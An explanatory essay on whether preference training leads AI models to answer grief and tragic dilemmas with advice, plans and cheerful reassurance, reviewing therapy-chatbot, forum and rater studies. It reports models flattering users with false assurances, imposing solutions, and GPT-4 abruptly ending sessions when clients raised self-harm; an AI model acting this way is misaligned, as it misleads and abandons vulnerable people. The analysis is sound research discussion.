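# Preference training and solution-oriented answers to tragic situations

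## What is a solution-oriented answer to a tragic situation, and how could training produce it?

A solution-oriented answer treats what a person describes as a problem with steps towards fixing it. When a user describes a death or a ruined relationship, chatbots often reply this way, with advice, a plan and an encouraging close. One proposed explanation starts with preference training, a stage in which developers adjust a language model to produce answers that people, or automated judges standing in for them, rate higher than the alternatives.

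In an invented example, a man writes that his father has just died. They had not spoken for six years, and he was going to visit the following week to make peace. He asks no question. Answer A offers condolences and then five steps towards closure: write the father a letter, talk to a relative who knew them both, hold a small private ceremony, see a grief counsellor, and mend some other strained relationship while there is time. It ends by assuring him that he will find peace, which some would class as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear, at the expense of accuracy or their interests). Answer B is three sentences: "The reconciliation you had planned can no longer happen. That is a loss on top of his death. What was your father like?" This is acknowledgement, which means saying plainly what the person has lost without proposing to repair it.

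The man can no longer reconcile with his father, because his father is dead. Some of the steps in answer A may be worth taking, but itLabels them closure, as if they amounted to reconciliation, and never tells him that reconciliation is impossible. He also never asked for steps. These are separate faults, since the five steps would still mislead him if he had asked how to put things right with his father. A test for one fault can therefore miss the other. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) built a benchmark of 230 invented requests for advice or support. They use the term "reverse displacement" for unrequested problem-solving in reply to someone who wanted emotional support. A different score records whether a reply addresses a hard constraint, meaning a fact that makes the obvious answer wrong. They apply that score only to scenarios with such a constraint, and their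 support-only scenarios have none by design.

Answer A still has some merit. Many bereaved people have what researchers call "unfinished business", meaning matters between them and the dead person that stayed incomplete, unspoken or unresolved. *Unfinished Business and Experiences of Bereaved Families of Patients with Cancer* reports a survey of 319 families in which over half said they had some, and those families also had higher levels of depression and grief. *The Unfinished Business Scale for Families* distinguishes unfulfilled wishes from unresolved conflicts, and the man in the example seems to have both. This association does not show that writing a letter to the dead brings relief, but the letter and the ceremony do have a basis in the theory of continuing bonds. *Growing around grief* summarises that theory as saying that healthy grieving can include keeping up a tie with the dead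 person through memories, symbolic objects and rituals. On that view, the steps might suit him in a month if someone offered them as ways of staying close to his father rather than of finishing with him. Answer B also has a weakness, because a question about his father is not enough if he is in danger or does not know whom to ring first.

### Two kinds of tragic situation

Here, a situation is tragic if it involves a loss that nobody can undo or a choice in which every option wrongs someone. The father's death is such a loss. The usual example of this kind of choice comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* retells it. A student whose brother died in the German offensive of 1940 wants to join the fight, but his mother lives with him and he is her one consolation. He believes he has a duty to fight and a duty to stay with her, and he cannot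 do both.

Neither kind requires the person to have done anything wrong. The same encyclopedia entry describes Bill, who is driving carefully and within the speed limit when a seven-year-old boy on a sled skids under his car and dies. Bill is not to blame, yet it would seem strange if he announced that he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the parents no apology. An assistant that hurried to tell him it was not his fault would be correct, but it would not address most of what troubles him.

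A solution-oriented answer would leave untouched something close to what philosophers call a moral remainder, which is whatever a person still owes or regrets after making the best available choice. The idea owes much to Bernard Williams, whose essay "Ethical Consistency", collected in *Problems of the Self*, concludes that moral conflicts are "neither systematically avoidable, nor all soluble without remainder".

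Williams compared beliefs with desires. Someone who finds that two of his beliefs cannot both be true, and decides which is false, thereby stops holding the false one. But a person who can satisfy only one of two desires may go on wanting the other thing, and if the chance has gone for good, the desire returns as regret. Williams held that conflicting duties resemble desires in this respect. The duty that a person sets aside, even for good reasons, does not turn out to have been a mistake. He may still act on it by trying to make amends to the people he let down. If it is too late for that, he may be left only with regret.

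Williams's extreme case is Agamemnon, who in Greek legend kills his daughter so that his fleet can sail for Troy. His responsibilities as commander may have outweighed everything else, but Williams thought it glib to call him irrational for lying awake afterwards. Agamemnon lies awake because he is certain of what he has done, not because he doubts that he chose well.

Some philosophers deny that genuine dilemmas exist. Kant, Mill and Ross assumed that an adequate moral theory leaves no room for them, and more recent opponents include Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman. The remainder can exist whether or not they are right. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) sides with the deniers but grants that a person who breaks an obligation without doing wrong may still owe an explanation, an apology or some effort to compensate.

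In *The Costs of Tragedy*, Martha Nussbaum (2000) distinguishes two questions people face when they choose. They always face the obvious question, which is what to do. Sometimes they also face the tragic question, which is whether any of the options is free from serious wrongdoing. A solution-oriented answer addresses only the obvious question, but an assistant can address both. Williams pointed out that when someone asks a friend "what ought I to do?", the friend can recommend one course without denying that the other claim was real. An assistant could likewise advise Sartre's student to enlist and also tell him that his mother would have cause to feel abandoned. The complaint against answer A is that it gives advice without this kind of acknowledgement.

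### The tasks around a loss

A death causes practical problems that can be solved, even though the death itself can't be undone. The most widely used account of this is the dual process model of the psychologists Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut. As *Coping Styles Utilized during Suicide and Sudden Death Bereavement* explains it, bereaved people face two kinds of strain. One concerns the loss itself, such as the relationship with the dead person or how they died. The other concerns life afterwards, such as legal and financial matters or a new role in the family. People move back and forth between the two. *My Tears Have Been My Food, Both Day and Night* gives everyday examples of the practical side, such as who will now file the taxes, buy the groceries and cook.

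Steps are the right answer to the practical side of a bereavement. Someone who has to arrange a funeral by Friday, or find someone to collect the children from school while she sits with her mother, needs times, names and phone numbers. Ariel and Laban give an example of the opposite failure, where a reply offers only reassurance to a user who needs steps. The user has lost a job, is scared, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A good reply acknowledges the fear and tells the user to file for unemployment that day.

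So whether an answer contains a list matters less than whether its steps address the tasks around the loss or the loss itself. One message can involve both. If the man in the example had added that the undertaker wanted a decision by noon, the best answer would help him with that decision without promising closure.

### How preference training works

An assistant begins as a pretrained language model, which developers train on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. This model continues text instead of answering it. Given the message about the father, it might write a second paragraph of the same confession.

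The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the pretrained model learns to imitate good replies to sample messages. People write these replies, or developers collect them from another model. After this stage, the model behaves like an assistant and has already picked up habits of tone and layout from the examples.

The next step is paired comparison, in which the model writes two answers to the same message and an observer rater, someone who judges answers to another person's message, marks the better one. For the man's message, the rater would choose between answers A and B, perhaps after a question about spreadsheets and before a request for a cover letter. The recipient, who wrote the message and is affected by the reply, usually doesn't rate the answers at this stage, although developers can also collect ratings from users.

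People cannot compare every answer that a model might write, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. It takes a message and an answer and returns a single score. Training raises the scores of answers that raters chose and lowers the scores of those they rejected, using a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. After training, the reward model can score answers to messages that no rater has seen.

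In the last step, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to the reference model, which is the model as it was before preference training. Without a restraint like this, the assistant can drift towards text that scores high but reads badly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes it as the de facto standard way of aligning language models with human preferences.

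*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) includes a reply about a friend's dead pet from a model trained this way, against a standard reward model and with a penalty of that kind. The reply opens with condolences, lists four numbered ways to help, and closes with a reminder that everyone grieves at their own pace. It has the same outline as answer A. But the person asking apparently wanted to know how to comfort the friend, which a person can do in steps. And one sample, without a reply from before the training to compare it with, cannot show where the outline came from.

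Direct preference optimisation shortens the procedure by skipping the separate reward model. It trains the assistant directly on the pairs, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Other variants replace the human rater with an automated judge, a language model that scores answers, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Such a rubric can explicitly reward suggestions. The rubric for supportive replies in *PEER* (2025), for example, includes a scale for suggestions that runs from 0 to 3. A reply with no suggestions gets 1, while a reply with sound suggestions that come too early, or with more than two at once, gets 2. Answer A therefore scores higher than answer B on that scale, although another part of the same rubric penalises rigid lists.

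### The explanation in four links

Put together, the explanation makes four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Observer raters prefer solution-oriented answers to the alternatives.
2. Reward models learn this preference and give such answers higher scores.
3. Training against those scores makes assistants more solution-oriented than they were before.
4. The habit reaches messages about losses and choices that have no solution.

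Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. Raters might like steps only where steps help. A reward model might give high scores for something that often accompanies solutions, such as length or a cheerful ending, rather than for the solutions themselves. And an assistant might already have given a lot of advice before raters compared any answers, because the example answers did, or because the text it first learned from included advice columns and forums.

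Ariel and Laban provide some direct but mixed evidence on the effect of training. They tested three published versions of OLMo-2, an open model of about seven billion parameters: the pretrained model, the model after training on example answers, and the model after direct preference optimisation. In scenarios where the person wanted only support, unrequested problem-solving was rarer in the last version than in the first, and most of the drop came at the example-answer stage. This does not support the claim that preference training strengthens the habit, though Ariel and Laban link the drop to the model's learning to follow instructions, which may have little to do with a tendency to give advice.

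Preference training did make the model much more practical in scenarios that called for it, where distress came with a practical constraint. The share of replies that offered comfort in place of substance was 52.3% before and after training on the example answers, and fell to 13.8% after preference optimisation. The support-only group has just 35 scenarios, all written by the researchers, and automated judges scored this comparison. The benchmark's distress scenarios cover stress, panic and anxiety as well as grief, so many of them may not closely resemble a tragic situation.

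The claim about cases with no solution could be true even if raters dislike solution-oriented answers to a loss. Suppose every rater who saw the message about the father chose answer B. If such messages made up one comparison in a thousand, and raters favoured clear steps in most of the others (a leaking boiler, a late tax return), the reward model could overgeneralise, learning to score steps highly even in replies to the bereaved son. If raters do favour advice to the bereaved, the same high score would accurately reflect their judgment.

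A reward model might favour solutions in response to loss because raters did, or because it overgeneralised from their choices on other messages. The assistant's reply might look identical in both cases, but a researcher could distinguish them by collecting raters' choices between answers to messages about loss and scoring the same pairs of answers with the reward model. If the scores didn't match the raters' choices, that would suggest overgeneralisation. A survey in which people preferred acknowledgement after a death would be evidence against the first explanation but not the second.

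## Do assistants answer loss with advice and plans?

Preference training can only explain solution-oriented answers to loss if assistants give them, and the evidence on that is mixed. Chatbots that researchers told to act as therapists offered solutions more often than human therapists did. In another experiment, though, AI made fewer practical suggestions than untrained people did. Very little of this research concerns irreversible losses.

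### Chatbots told to act as therapists

The most detailed counts come from Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*. They built a system called BOLT to record what a chatbot does when a user asks it to play therapist. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, which are all old models now. The prompt began "Act as if you're a professional therapist" and was based on prompts that people had shared in mental health forums.

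Testing a chatbot on distressed people would have been risky, so Chiu and colleagues simulated the sessions in two ways. In one, a model wrote the therapist's next turn in the transcript of a real session. In the other, GPT-4 read a transcript and then played that client in a conversation of up to 20 turns with a different therapist. The transcripts came from public videos of 259 sessions, mostly of motivational interviewing, a method for helping people change habits such as heavy drinking. Earlier researchers had judged 155 of the sessions high-quality and 104 low-quality.

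A GPT-based classifier then labelled each therapist turn with whichever of 13 behaviours it contained. Six were reflections, in which the therapist restates something about the client, such as a need, an emotion or a strength. Three were types of open question, and two were solutions (problem-solving and planning). The other two were normalising, which includes reassurance and sympathy, and psychoeducation, which means teaching the client about symptoms or coping. For some of these behaviours, the table gives the percentage of turns that contained them.

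| Behaviour | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama2-13b | Average human | High-quality human | Low-quality human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | 57.8 | 49.2 | 34.4 | 25.9 | 21.2 | 30.5 |
| Planning | 57.1 | 42.6 | 36.2 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
| Normalising | 45.5 | 36.9 | 24.9 | 20.5 | 17.8 | 23.2 |
| Reflections on needs | 40.0 | 32.3 | 34.5 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 20.6 |
| Reflections on strengths | 39.1 | 32.1 | 21.9 | 9.5 | 12.8 | 6.2 |
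| Questions on experiences | 29.8 | 29.9 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 48.9 | 39.1 |
| Questions on emotions | 2.2 | 1.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 10.1 |

Chiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 offered problem-solving more often than the average human therapist by 31.9 percentage points, and Llama2-13b by 8.5 points. GPT-4 offered it more than twice as often as the average therapist, and Llama2-13b about a third more often. All four models offered it more often than even the low-quality therapists. The gap didn't depend on GPT-4 playing the client, because GPT-4 still offered problem-solving in 44.2% of its turns when answering real clients.

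When clients shared negative emotions, GPT-4 responded with problem-solving 18.1 points more often than the average therapist did. This is the closest result to how assistants answer messages about loss. Chiu and colleagues suspect that preference training is responsible but did not test that.

The models only partly resembled low-quality therapists. They reflected on clients' needs and strengths more than human therapists did, whereas low-quality therapists did so less than high-quality ones. GPT-4 reflected on strengths about three times as often as the high-quality therapists, and Chiu and colleagues doubt that this much is desirable. Telling someone how strong they have been is more like an encouraging closing line than an acknowledgement. GPT-4 also rarely asked how the client felt.

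These percentages are rough, because the classifier's macro-F1 was 57.7%, against 14.1% for random guessing. Macro-F1 averages a score across the 13 behaviours, and that score falls when the classifier applies a label wrongly or misses a behaviour. If errors were equally common in human and model turns, they would mostly make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one. But the error rates may have differed, because models tend to write longer turns.

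Length could also inflate the counts directly, since a longer turn has more room for a suggestion. *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5's turns were about twice as long as human therapists' turns. But length can't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-3.5 asked fewer questions than the human therapists in the table.

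To study how therapy sessions seem to the client, Wang and colleagues gave a language model a profile of a client's problems, symptoms and personality, had it talk to a chatbot therapist, and then had it fill in questionnaires that psychologists give to real clients. The chatbots were Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral. They used emotion words between 1.27 and 2.16 times as often as human therapists, and the excess was greatest for positive emotions. Wang and colleagues also noticed that the chatbots overused phrases such as "It is understandable". Human therapists, especially in the better sessions, did more to help clients explore what was troubling them.

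The simulated clients reported about as good a bond with the chatbots as with human therapists, but they rated their feelings about the sessions lower than in high-quality human therapy. Since the clients were language models, those ratings are weak evidence about how a person would feel. The word counts don't have this problem, but they concern tone, and Wang and colleagues did not measure advice.

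*Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4 with peer counsellors, lay people with 25 to 40 hours of training in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and revise unhelpful thoughts. Over 18 months, seven of the counsellors refined a prompt that told the model to use CBT. The researchers then took 27 public sessions between counsellors and real clients and fed the clients' messages to the prompted GPT-4. Three licensed psychologists reviewed both versions of each session without knowing which was which.

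The psychologists thought GPT-4 kept sessions more organised and stayed closer to CBT. But it lectured clients and told them how to fix their problems. One psychologist wrote that in one session it "imposed a solution without asking the client for initial ideas". The human counsellors drifted off topic more, but they asked more about the client's life. When a client mentioned that some training would take three years longer than expected, the counsellor replied "Oh wow... 3 years??", and the client explained that this came on top of four years already planned. GPT-4 did not follow up on the same remark.

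The study's design probably exaggerates some of this. The clients' lines were fixed in advance, so nobody could interrupt GPT-4 or tell it that a suggestion missed the point. For this reason, Iftikhar and colleagues did not analyse the psychologists' numerical scores, so the comparison is qualitative. The prompt also told the model to identify and challenge unhelpful thoughts, but the human counsellors followed the same manual and were less inclined to impose solutions.

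GPT-4 failed in a different way when clients mentioned depression, self-harm or suicide. It would end the session abruptly, which one psychologist called abandonment, so a person in that position would have received neither a plan nor acknowledgement.

None of these three studies examined anything close to a tragic situation. A client who wants to drink less has a problem that practical steps can help with, and a therapist who never offered any would be failing that client. The studies show that the tested models offered solutions or comforting phrases more readily than trained people did, but this is weak evidence about what the same models would have told the man whose father had died.

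### Upbeat answers without a decisive step

An encouraging tone and a firm recommendation do not always go together. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four models' answers to 11,565 posts on Reddit's relationship advice forum with the highest-voted comment on each post that met a minimum length. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek v3.2 and Ministral 8B, most of them small or cheap. Each received the text of the post with no instructions.

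In one post, a man who had saved for eight years to buy a house resented that his girlfriend of three years, who earned less, would contribute little. He wondered whether to break up with her. The top comment called him selfish and told him to break up with her because she deserved better. A model thanked him for sharing his feelings, gave him a numbered list of things to consider, and offered to help him plan the conversation with her.

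The models' answers were more positive in wording than the commenters', averaging 0.84 against 0.13 on a measure of positivity, but they favoured leaving less. Van Nuenen scored how far each answer's language favoured leaving over staying, and the commenters averaged 0.58 while the models ranged from 0.20 to 0.40. The gap was wider on 153 posts, many about controlling partners or infidelity, where at least 70% of the comments favoured leaving. On those posts, the top comments scored 0.87 and the models scored between 0.34 and 0.57.

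These models did offer solutions. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries, and perhaps couples counselling, to a woman whose husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment told her to start making an exit plan. Both are advice, but only the first treats the marriage as something to repair. If the marriage is beyond repair, the model's gentler answer is the more solution-oriented of the two, because it offers steps towards saving something she has already lost. Counting forceful instructions or measuring positive words would not show this difference.

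The forum is also an unusual baseline. Its voters reward blunt, confident answers, and van Nuenen chose it for that reason, without claiming that its advice is right. Friends or relatives might hedge more. Many of the posts also describe relationships that the poster can still change or leave, so these situations are only partly like a death.

*Incongruent Positivity* (Almajed and ALdayel, 2025) compares human and model replies to 379 posts from Reddit forums for grief and for stress, and to 366 milder posts asking for general or relationship advice. The study paired the highest-ranked human reply to each post with one from Llama 3.2 1B. Annotators marked replies that dismissed the person's concern, minimised it with generic advice, or offered unrealistic hopes and solutions. The model was more prone than people to unrealistic positivity, particularly in reply to the grief and stress posts.

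This supports the complaint about upbeat answers, but with large reservations. The model has about one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and larger models may judge tone better. The serious group also combines grief with stress, so it includes posts about overwork as well as posts about a death. The labels also mix tone with advice. In one of the examples for annotators, a student too burned out to study is told that everyone goes through this and that drinking water and walking daily would help. That reply both makes light of the problem and proposes steps, so a single label can't show which one made the reply bad.

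### The finding that AI gives fewer suggestions than people

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) provides the main evidence against the idea that AI rushes to solutions. Participants received a reply written by either an AI or a person. The researchers told some participants that an AI reply came from a person, and others that a person's reply came from an AI. This let them separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label.

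The AI replies made recipients feel more heard than the human ones did, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. Believing that a reply came from AI made people feel less heard. According to USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, an account from the researchers' own business school, the two effects on feeling heard roughly cancelled out. The AI replies were also associated with more hope and less distress.

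In a follow-up study, observers judged what the replies contained. Yin, Jia and Wakslak report that the AI was more disciplined than people about offering emotional support and avoided excessive practical suggestions. USC Marshall quotes Yin as explaining that people often want to validate someone who is complaining to them but don't know how to do it well.

This result seriously weakens any claim that AI gives more advice than people do. The recipients were real people, whereas the therapy studies relied on simulated clients or old transcripts. The result also fits van Nuenen's finding that models used phrases of empathy and validation at more than 100 times the commenters' rate.

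The result probably differs from the therapy studies because the comparison groups differ. The human responders in Yin, Jia and Wakslak's study had no training, while Chiu and colleagues compared models with practising therapists, who learn to hold back from advice. A model could give advice more often than therapists but less often than untrained people. Suppose it makes suggestions in half of its replies and untrained people do so in 70% of theirs (both figures are invented). It would seem restrained compared with them, but pushy compared with a therapist who makes suggestions in a quarter of turns. The therapists' own figures are consistent with this explanation, since the low-quality therapists offered problem-solving in 30.5% of turns and the high-quality ones in 21.2%.

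Prompts also affect how often models offer solutions. When Chiu and colleagues added an instruction to "focus less on offering possible solutions to client's problem", GPT-4's rate of problem-solving fell from 47.6% to 26.5%, almost exactly the human average. Both Llama models dropped by 14 to 16 points, but GPT-3.5 barely changed, going from 40.1% to 39.2%. A prompt that asked for emotional support might therefore be enough to reverse a comparison between models and people, at least for some models. Someone writing to a chatbot about a death is unlikely to add either kind of instruction, so the default behaviour matters more.

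Models also differ under the same prompt. GPT-4 and Llama2-13b were 23 points apart on problem-solving. In van Nuenen's study, DeepSeek told a woman to run from a boyfriend who belittled her housework, while GPT-4.1-nano gave her an analysis in seven numbered parts. It is therefore hard to generalize from one model to AI as a whole, or from 2023 and 2024 results to the assistants people use in 2026.

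The studies also measured different things. Chiu and colleagues count a turn as problem-solving if it contains any suggestion, while the finding about people concerns giving too many suggestions. An assistant that ends every reply with one gentle suggestion would do badly on the first measure and well on the second. Comparing one model, with no special prompt, against both therapists and untrained people on the same messages would settle the matter, but none of these studies did so.

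### Tests on grief and dilemmas

Researchers have published few tests of how 2025 and 2026 models answer people in tragic situations, and designed most of them to measure something else.

The largest study is *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), an audit that put 19 short case descriptions to 41 models from eight developers. One case, a person whose spouse died three weeks earlier, served as a control because it describes ordinary grief, while most of the others describe conditions for which treatment would be reasonable. Each case came in three versions, written as if by a clinician, a relative or the person affected, and five different questions followed each version. Each model answered every combination three times, which makes 1,845 answers about the bereaved spouse.

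Those answers are limited evidence about unrequested advice because the questions ask about recommendations. When the bereaved person is the speaker, the most open question is "What would you recommend for me?", so a model that recommends something is doing what the person asked. The other four ask whether the model would recommend any medication, therapy, procedure or app, and a model can answer no. Across the whole audit, models more often recommended treatments they had rated below zero for the same case when asked these narrower questions, though usually with conditions.

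Flathers and colleagues also recorded which treatments and resources each answer named, but not whether it acknowledged the death. A reply that spent three paragraphs on the marriage and then mentioned one support group would look much the same in their data as one that gave only the group's name. They plan to publish the full set of answers, so other researchers could check them for acknowledgement.

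In some smaller examples, models respond to grief without offering a plan. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) compares how three models, labelled LLaMA, GPT and MedGemma, answer people who care for a relative. These carers are often grieving for someone who is still alive but changed. LLaMA called it heartbreaking to watch a relative lose her independence, and GPT told a carer that a mixture of sadness and relief was understandable. In other replies, GPT added suggestions for next steps, and LLaMA claimed to have "been there too" before suggesting ways to make mealtimes more engaging. These excerpts are too few to show how often each kind of reply occurs.

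*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) includes a test conversation in which the user writes as a father who lost a baby three months earlier and feels that his grief counts for less than his partner's. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, told him that he had lost his child and did not have to qualify his grief. It then asked how he and his partner were coping with each other. He replied that the question made him feel he was supposed to make it about the two of them, when he only wanted someone to say that he had lost his son too. The model answered, "You lost him too. You lost your son."

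That is acknowledgement in the strict sense, and it came from a model with modern training. A recent assistant can therefore give the kind of answer that critics find missing, although one conversation cannot show how often this happens. The exchange also suggests that asking a question is not always a safe alternative to giving advice. A caring question about the relationship gave the father another duty to think about, as a list of steps might have done.

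There is even less evidence about other tragic situations. None of these studies reports separate results for people facing a terminal illness, people who feel guilty about something they can never put right, or choices in which every option wrongs someone. Van Nuenen cites earlier work with Sachdeva in which models often disagreed with one another about everyday moral dilemmas. But that work examines which side a model takes, so it would not show whether a model that advised Sartre's student well also mentioned what he would owe his mother if he left.

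A more direct test would give current assistants messages like the one about the father, with no system prompt and no question. It would then repeat the messages with a request for help added. Judges would need to record separately whether each answer acknowledged the loss, whether it offered steps, and whether those steps dealt with practical tasks or promised to fix something that could not be fixed. Without the version that asks for help, an assistant that never gives advice would get a perfect score.

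## What do raters prefer in answers to distress, and do the bereaved agree?

Preference training can teach an assistant to offer solutions only if raters tend to choose answers that offer them, for at least some kinds of message. People rate specific suggestions highly for everyday troubles, such as a missed promotion. But bereaved people have most often named advice and encouragement to recover as the unhelpful responses they received. It is less clear which answers observers would choose for a bereaved person.

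### Specific suggestions for everyday troubles

In research published in the journal *Emotion*, Yuhui Chen, Belén López-Pérez and Sarah Walker ran five studies with 1,233 participants in all to find out what makes a comforting message work. According to the University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026), they compared messages from people with messages from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The messages responded to ordinary troubles, such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house.

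A preprint of the research, *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, sets out most of the design.

| Study | Participants | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first part | 279 | Do models comfort people in the same ways as humans? | Largely, with some differences between models |
| 1, second part | 309 | Whose messages help more? | The models' messages, both in how people felt and in how supportive they found them |
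| 2 | 196 | Does validating the person's feelings explain the difference? | No |
| 3 | 188 | Do specific, usable tactics explain it? | Yes, they are a key factor |

These samples add up to 972 people, so the published version is larger. The researchers' commentary, CNA's *AI can be more comforting than a person*, mentions 390 participants in one comparison of human and model messages. It also describes two experiments on specific suggestions, where the preprint has one. In the comparison, participants imagined a situation that would make them angry, sad or afraid, and then read a reply without being told who wrote it. They found the models' replies more supportive than human replies for anger and fear. In the fear scenario, the models' replies also left people calmer, but they didn't reduce fear more than human replies did. The researchers found no reliable difference for sadness.

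The experiments on suggestions are the most relevant to preference training. Messages with specific, realistic suggestions comforted people more and improved some of their emotions, whether a person or a model had written them. Human messages that offered comparable help did as well as the models' messages. Length does not appear to explain the effect, though models usually write more than people do and a longer message might seem more caring. According to *Zamiast "nie martw się"* (2026), a Polish news report from Spider's Web, the last experiment matched the messages for length and the suggestions still helped.

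If people like these participants were choosing between answers in preference training, they would probably choose the ones with steps, and they might be right to. Someone furious about a missed promotion can put off resigning until the morning and prepare three questions for the manager, and a reply that suggests this may be better than one that only sympathises. In an earlier version of *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, the messages that people found more supportive also improved their feelings more. The same people reported both, though, so a general liking for a message could have raised both.

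This is good evidence for the first link when the trouble is mild and something can still be done about it. It doesn't extend easily to the man whose father died before they could make peace. The researchers deliberately left out depression, trauma and suicidal thoughts, according to Spider's Web, and did not examine prolonged distress, according to Digital Trends' *AI is becoming the shoulder we cry on, and that worries me*. Another reason for caution is that the models had no advantage for sadness, the closest of the three emotions to grief. Concrete steps may help less with sadness than with anger, or the human writers may have been better at comforting sad people.

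The suggestions in these studies were also not all solutions. The researchers define actionable support as specific tactics for managing an emotion, such as breathing techniques and step-by-step ways of rethinking a situation. A breathing exercise may help a bereaved man get through an evening without implying that anything can repair his loss. The problem with answer A, which offers him five steps towards closure, is that it promises such a repair. These experiments would not detect that problem, because a promise to fix a missed promotion or an untidy kitchen may well be true.

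The finding on validation is similarly narrow. According to Durham University, where Walker works, adding or removing sentences that validate feelings, such as "I totally understand why you feel sad", made no difference to how helpful people found the messages. But answer B names what the man has lost rather than what he feels, and he might value that even if a sentence like the one above would not help him.

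### Whether people vote for a cheerful tone

The explanation also depends on raters liking upbeat answers. Arena has data on this from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. After finding that length and formatting affected votes, Arena looked at emojis and tone. It had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, sort the chatbots' messages in each conversation into five tones, from very negative to very positive.

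Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena thinks may reflect requests such as "Roast me". When Arena adjusted its rankings for style and tone, expressive models such as Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose.

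Arena notes that its analysis is observational. Developers who make their models cheerful may also make them more capable, so voters could be rewarding better answers that happen to sound cheerful. Positive tone still had a strong effect when Arena ran the analysis without the formatting measures. This doesn't rule out other explanations, because the estimated effect of tone then includes the effect of any formatting that tends to accompany it.

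Voters could like a cheerful tone without liking optimism about what will happen. Arena told the classifier to judge only the manner of speech, not how positive or negative the content was. "Positive" meant friendly, supportive and slightly cheerful, so a gentle reply saying that nothing can bring the father back might count as positive, while a dry list of steps that promised closure might count as neutral. The scale also has no category for a sad or solemn answer, since "negative" meant dismissive, critical or frustrated. The 78% figure therefore mostly shows that people prefer enthusiasm to rudeness, and it is weak evidence about whether they would prefer answer A to answer B.

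The voters on Chatbot Arena wrote the prompts themselves, so they judged the answers as recipients rather than observers. But Arena did not report separate results for messages about distress, and someone asking for a poem or code may want a very different tone from someone in mourning.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found almost no preference for a positive tone in HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset of human choices. In each of its roughly 169,000 pairs of answers, a person chose one and rejected the other. The chosen answers expressed slightly more joy and love, and the rejected ones slightly more anger, but the two groups overlapped almost completely. The correlation between positive sentiment and being chosen was about 0.017, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Polite phrases made no noticeable difference either.

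Some of that overlap may come from how the dataset stores its answers. Each record holds the whole conversation followed by the final answer, so the two records in a pair share most of their text. Oprea and Bâra extracted the final answers to train their reward models, but they report the same maximum length, 10,991 characters, for the chosen and the rejected texts, which would be unlikely if they had measured only the final answers. If the tone scores also covered whole conversations, the shared text would have hidden much of any real difference.

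Both results could also be right. Chatbot Arena compares models from different companies, and some of these models are much more exuberant than others. The answers in the older dataset came from similar early assistants, so they may rarely have differed much in tone.

One pair from the dataset shows how hard it is to tell what a rater was rewarding. A user says that getting drunk makes them feel much better. The chosen answer suggests deep breaths or mindfulness when the user feels stressed. In the rejected answer, the assistant says it is glad the user is enjoying their alcohol and asks how they feel when they don't drink. The rater chose the answer that gave advice over the one that asked a question, but could have done so only because the rejected answer also approved of heavy drinking.

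Raters may also like a familiar combination of elements more than any single one. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues suggest in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* that models have learned a popular template for expressing empathy, built from tactics such as validating feelings and paraphrasing. If such a template often includes suggestions, raters could keep choosing answers that contain them while mostly responding to the sympathy, and the assistant would learn to give advice that raters hadn't particularly wanted.

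### What bereaved people found helpful

Most studies of bereavement support are much older than chatbots, and they concern help from other people. Lehman, Ellard and Wortman, in *Social Support for the Bereaved* (1986), asked 94 bereaved people which attempts to support them had helped and which had not. They most often named contact with someone in a similar position and chances to express their feelings as helpful, and advice and encouragement to recover as unhelpful.

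Answer A contains both of the things these people most often found unhelpful. It gives the man five pieces of advice and assures him that he will find peace. Answer B asks what his father was like, which gives him a chance to express his feelings. Breer's *Social Support and the Bereaved Widow* offers some support for that question, since widows found it very helpful to talk about the person who had died.

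Lehman and colleagues also asked 100 other people what they would do or say to help someone who was bereaved. The researchers classed most of their answers as helpful. Ordinary people therefore seem to know fairly well what to say to the bereaved, at least when they can think about it calmly. They may find it harder in the conversation itself, when someone is crying and a suggestion is the easiest way to fill an uncomfortable silence.

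This matters for the first link because observer raters are more like the 100 than like a flustered friend. They aren't facing anyone who is crying, and they can take their time. If they draw on the same knowledge, they might choose answer B. Any habit of giving advice about loss would then have to come from elsewhere, such as raters' choices about practical problems.

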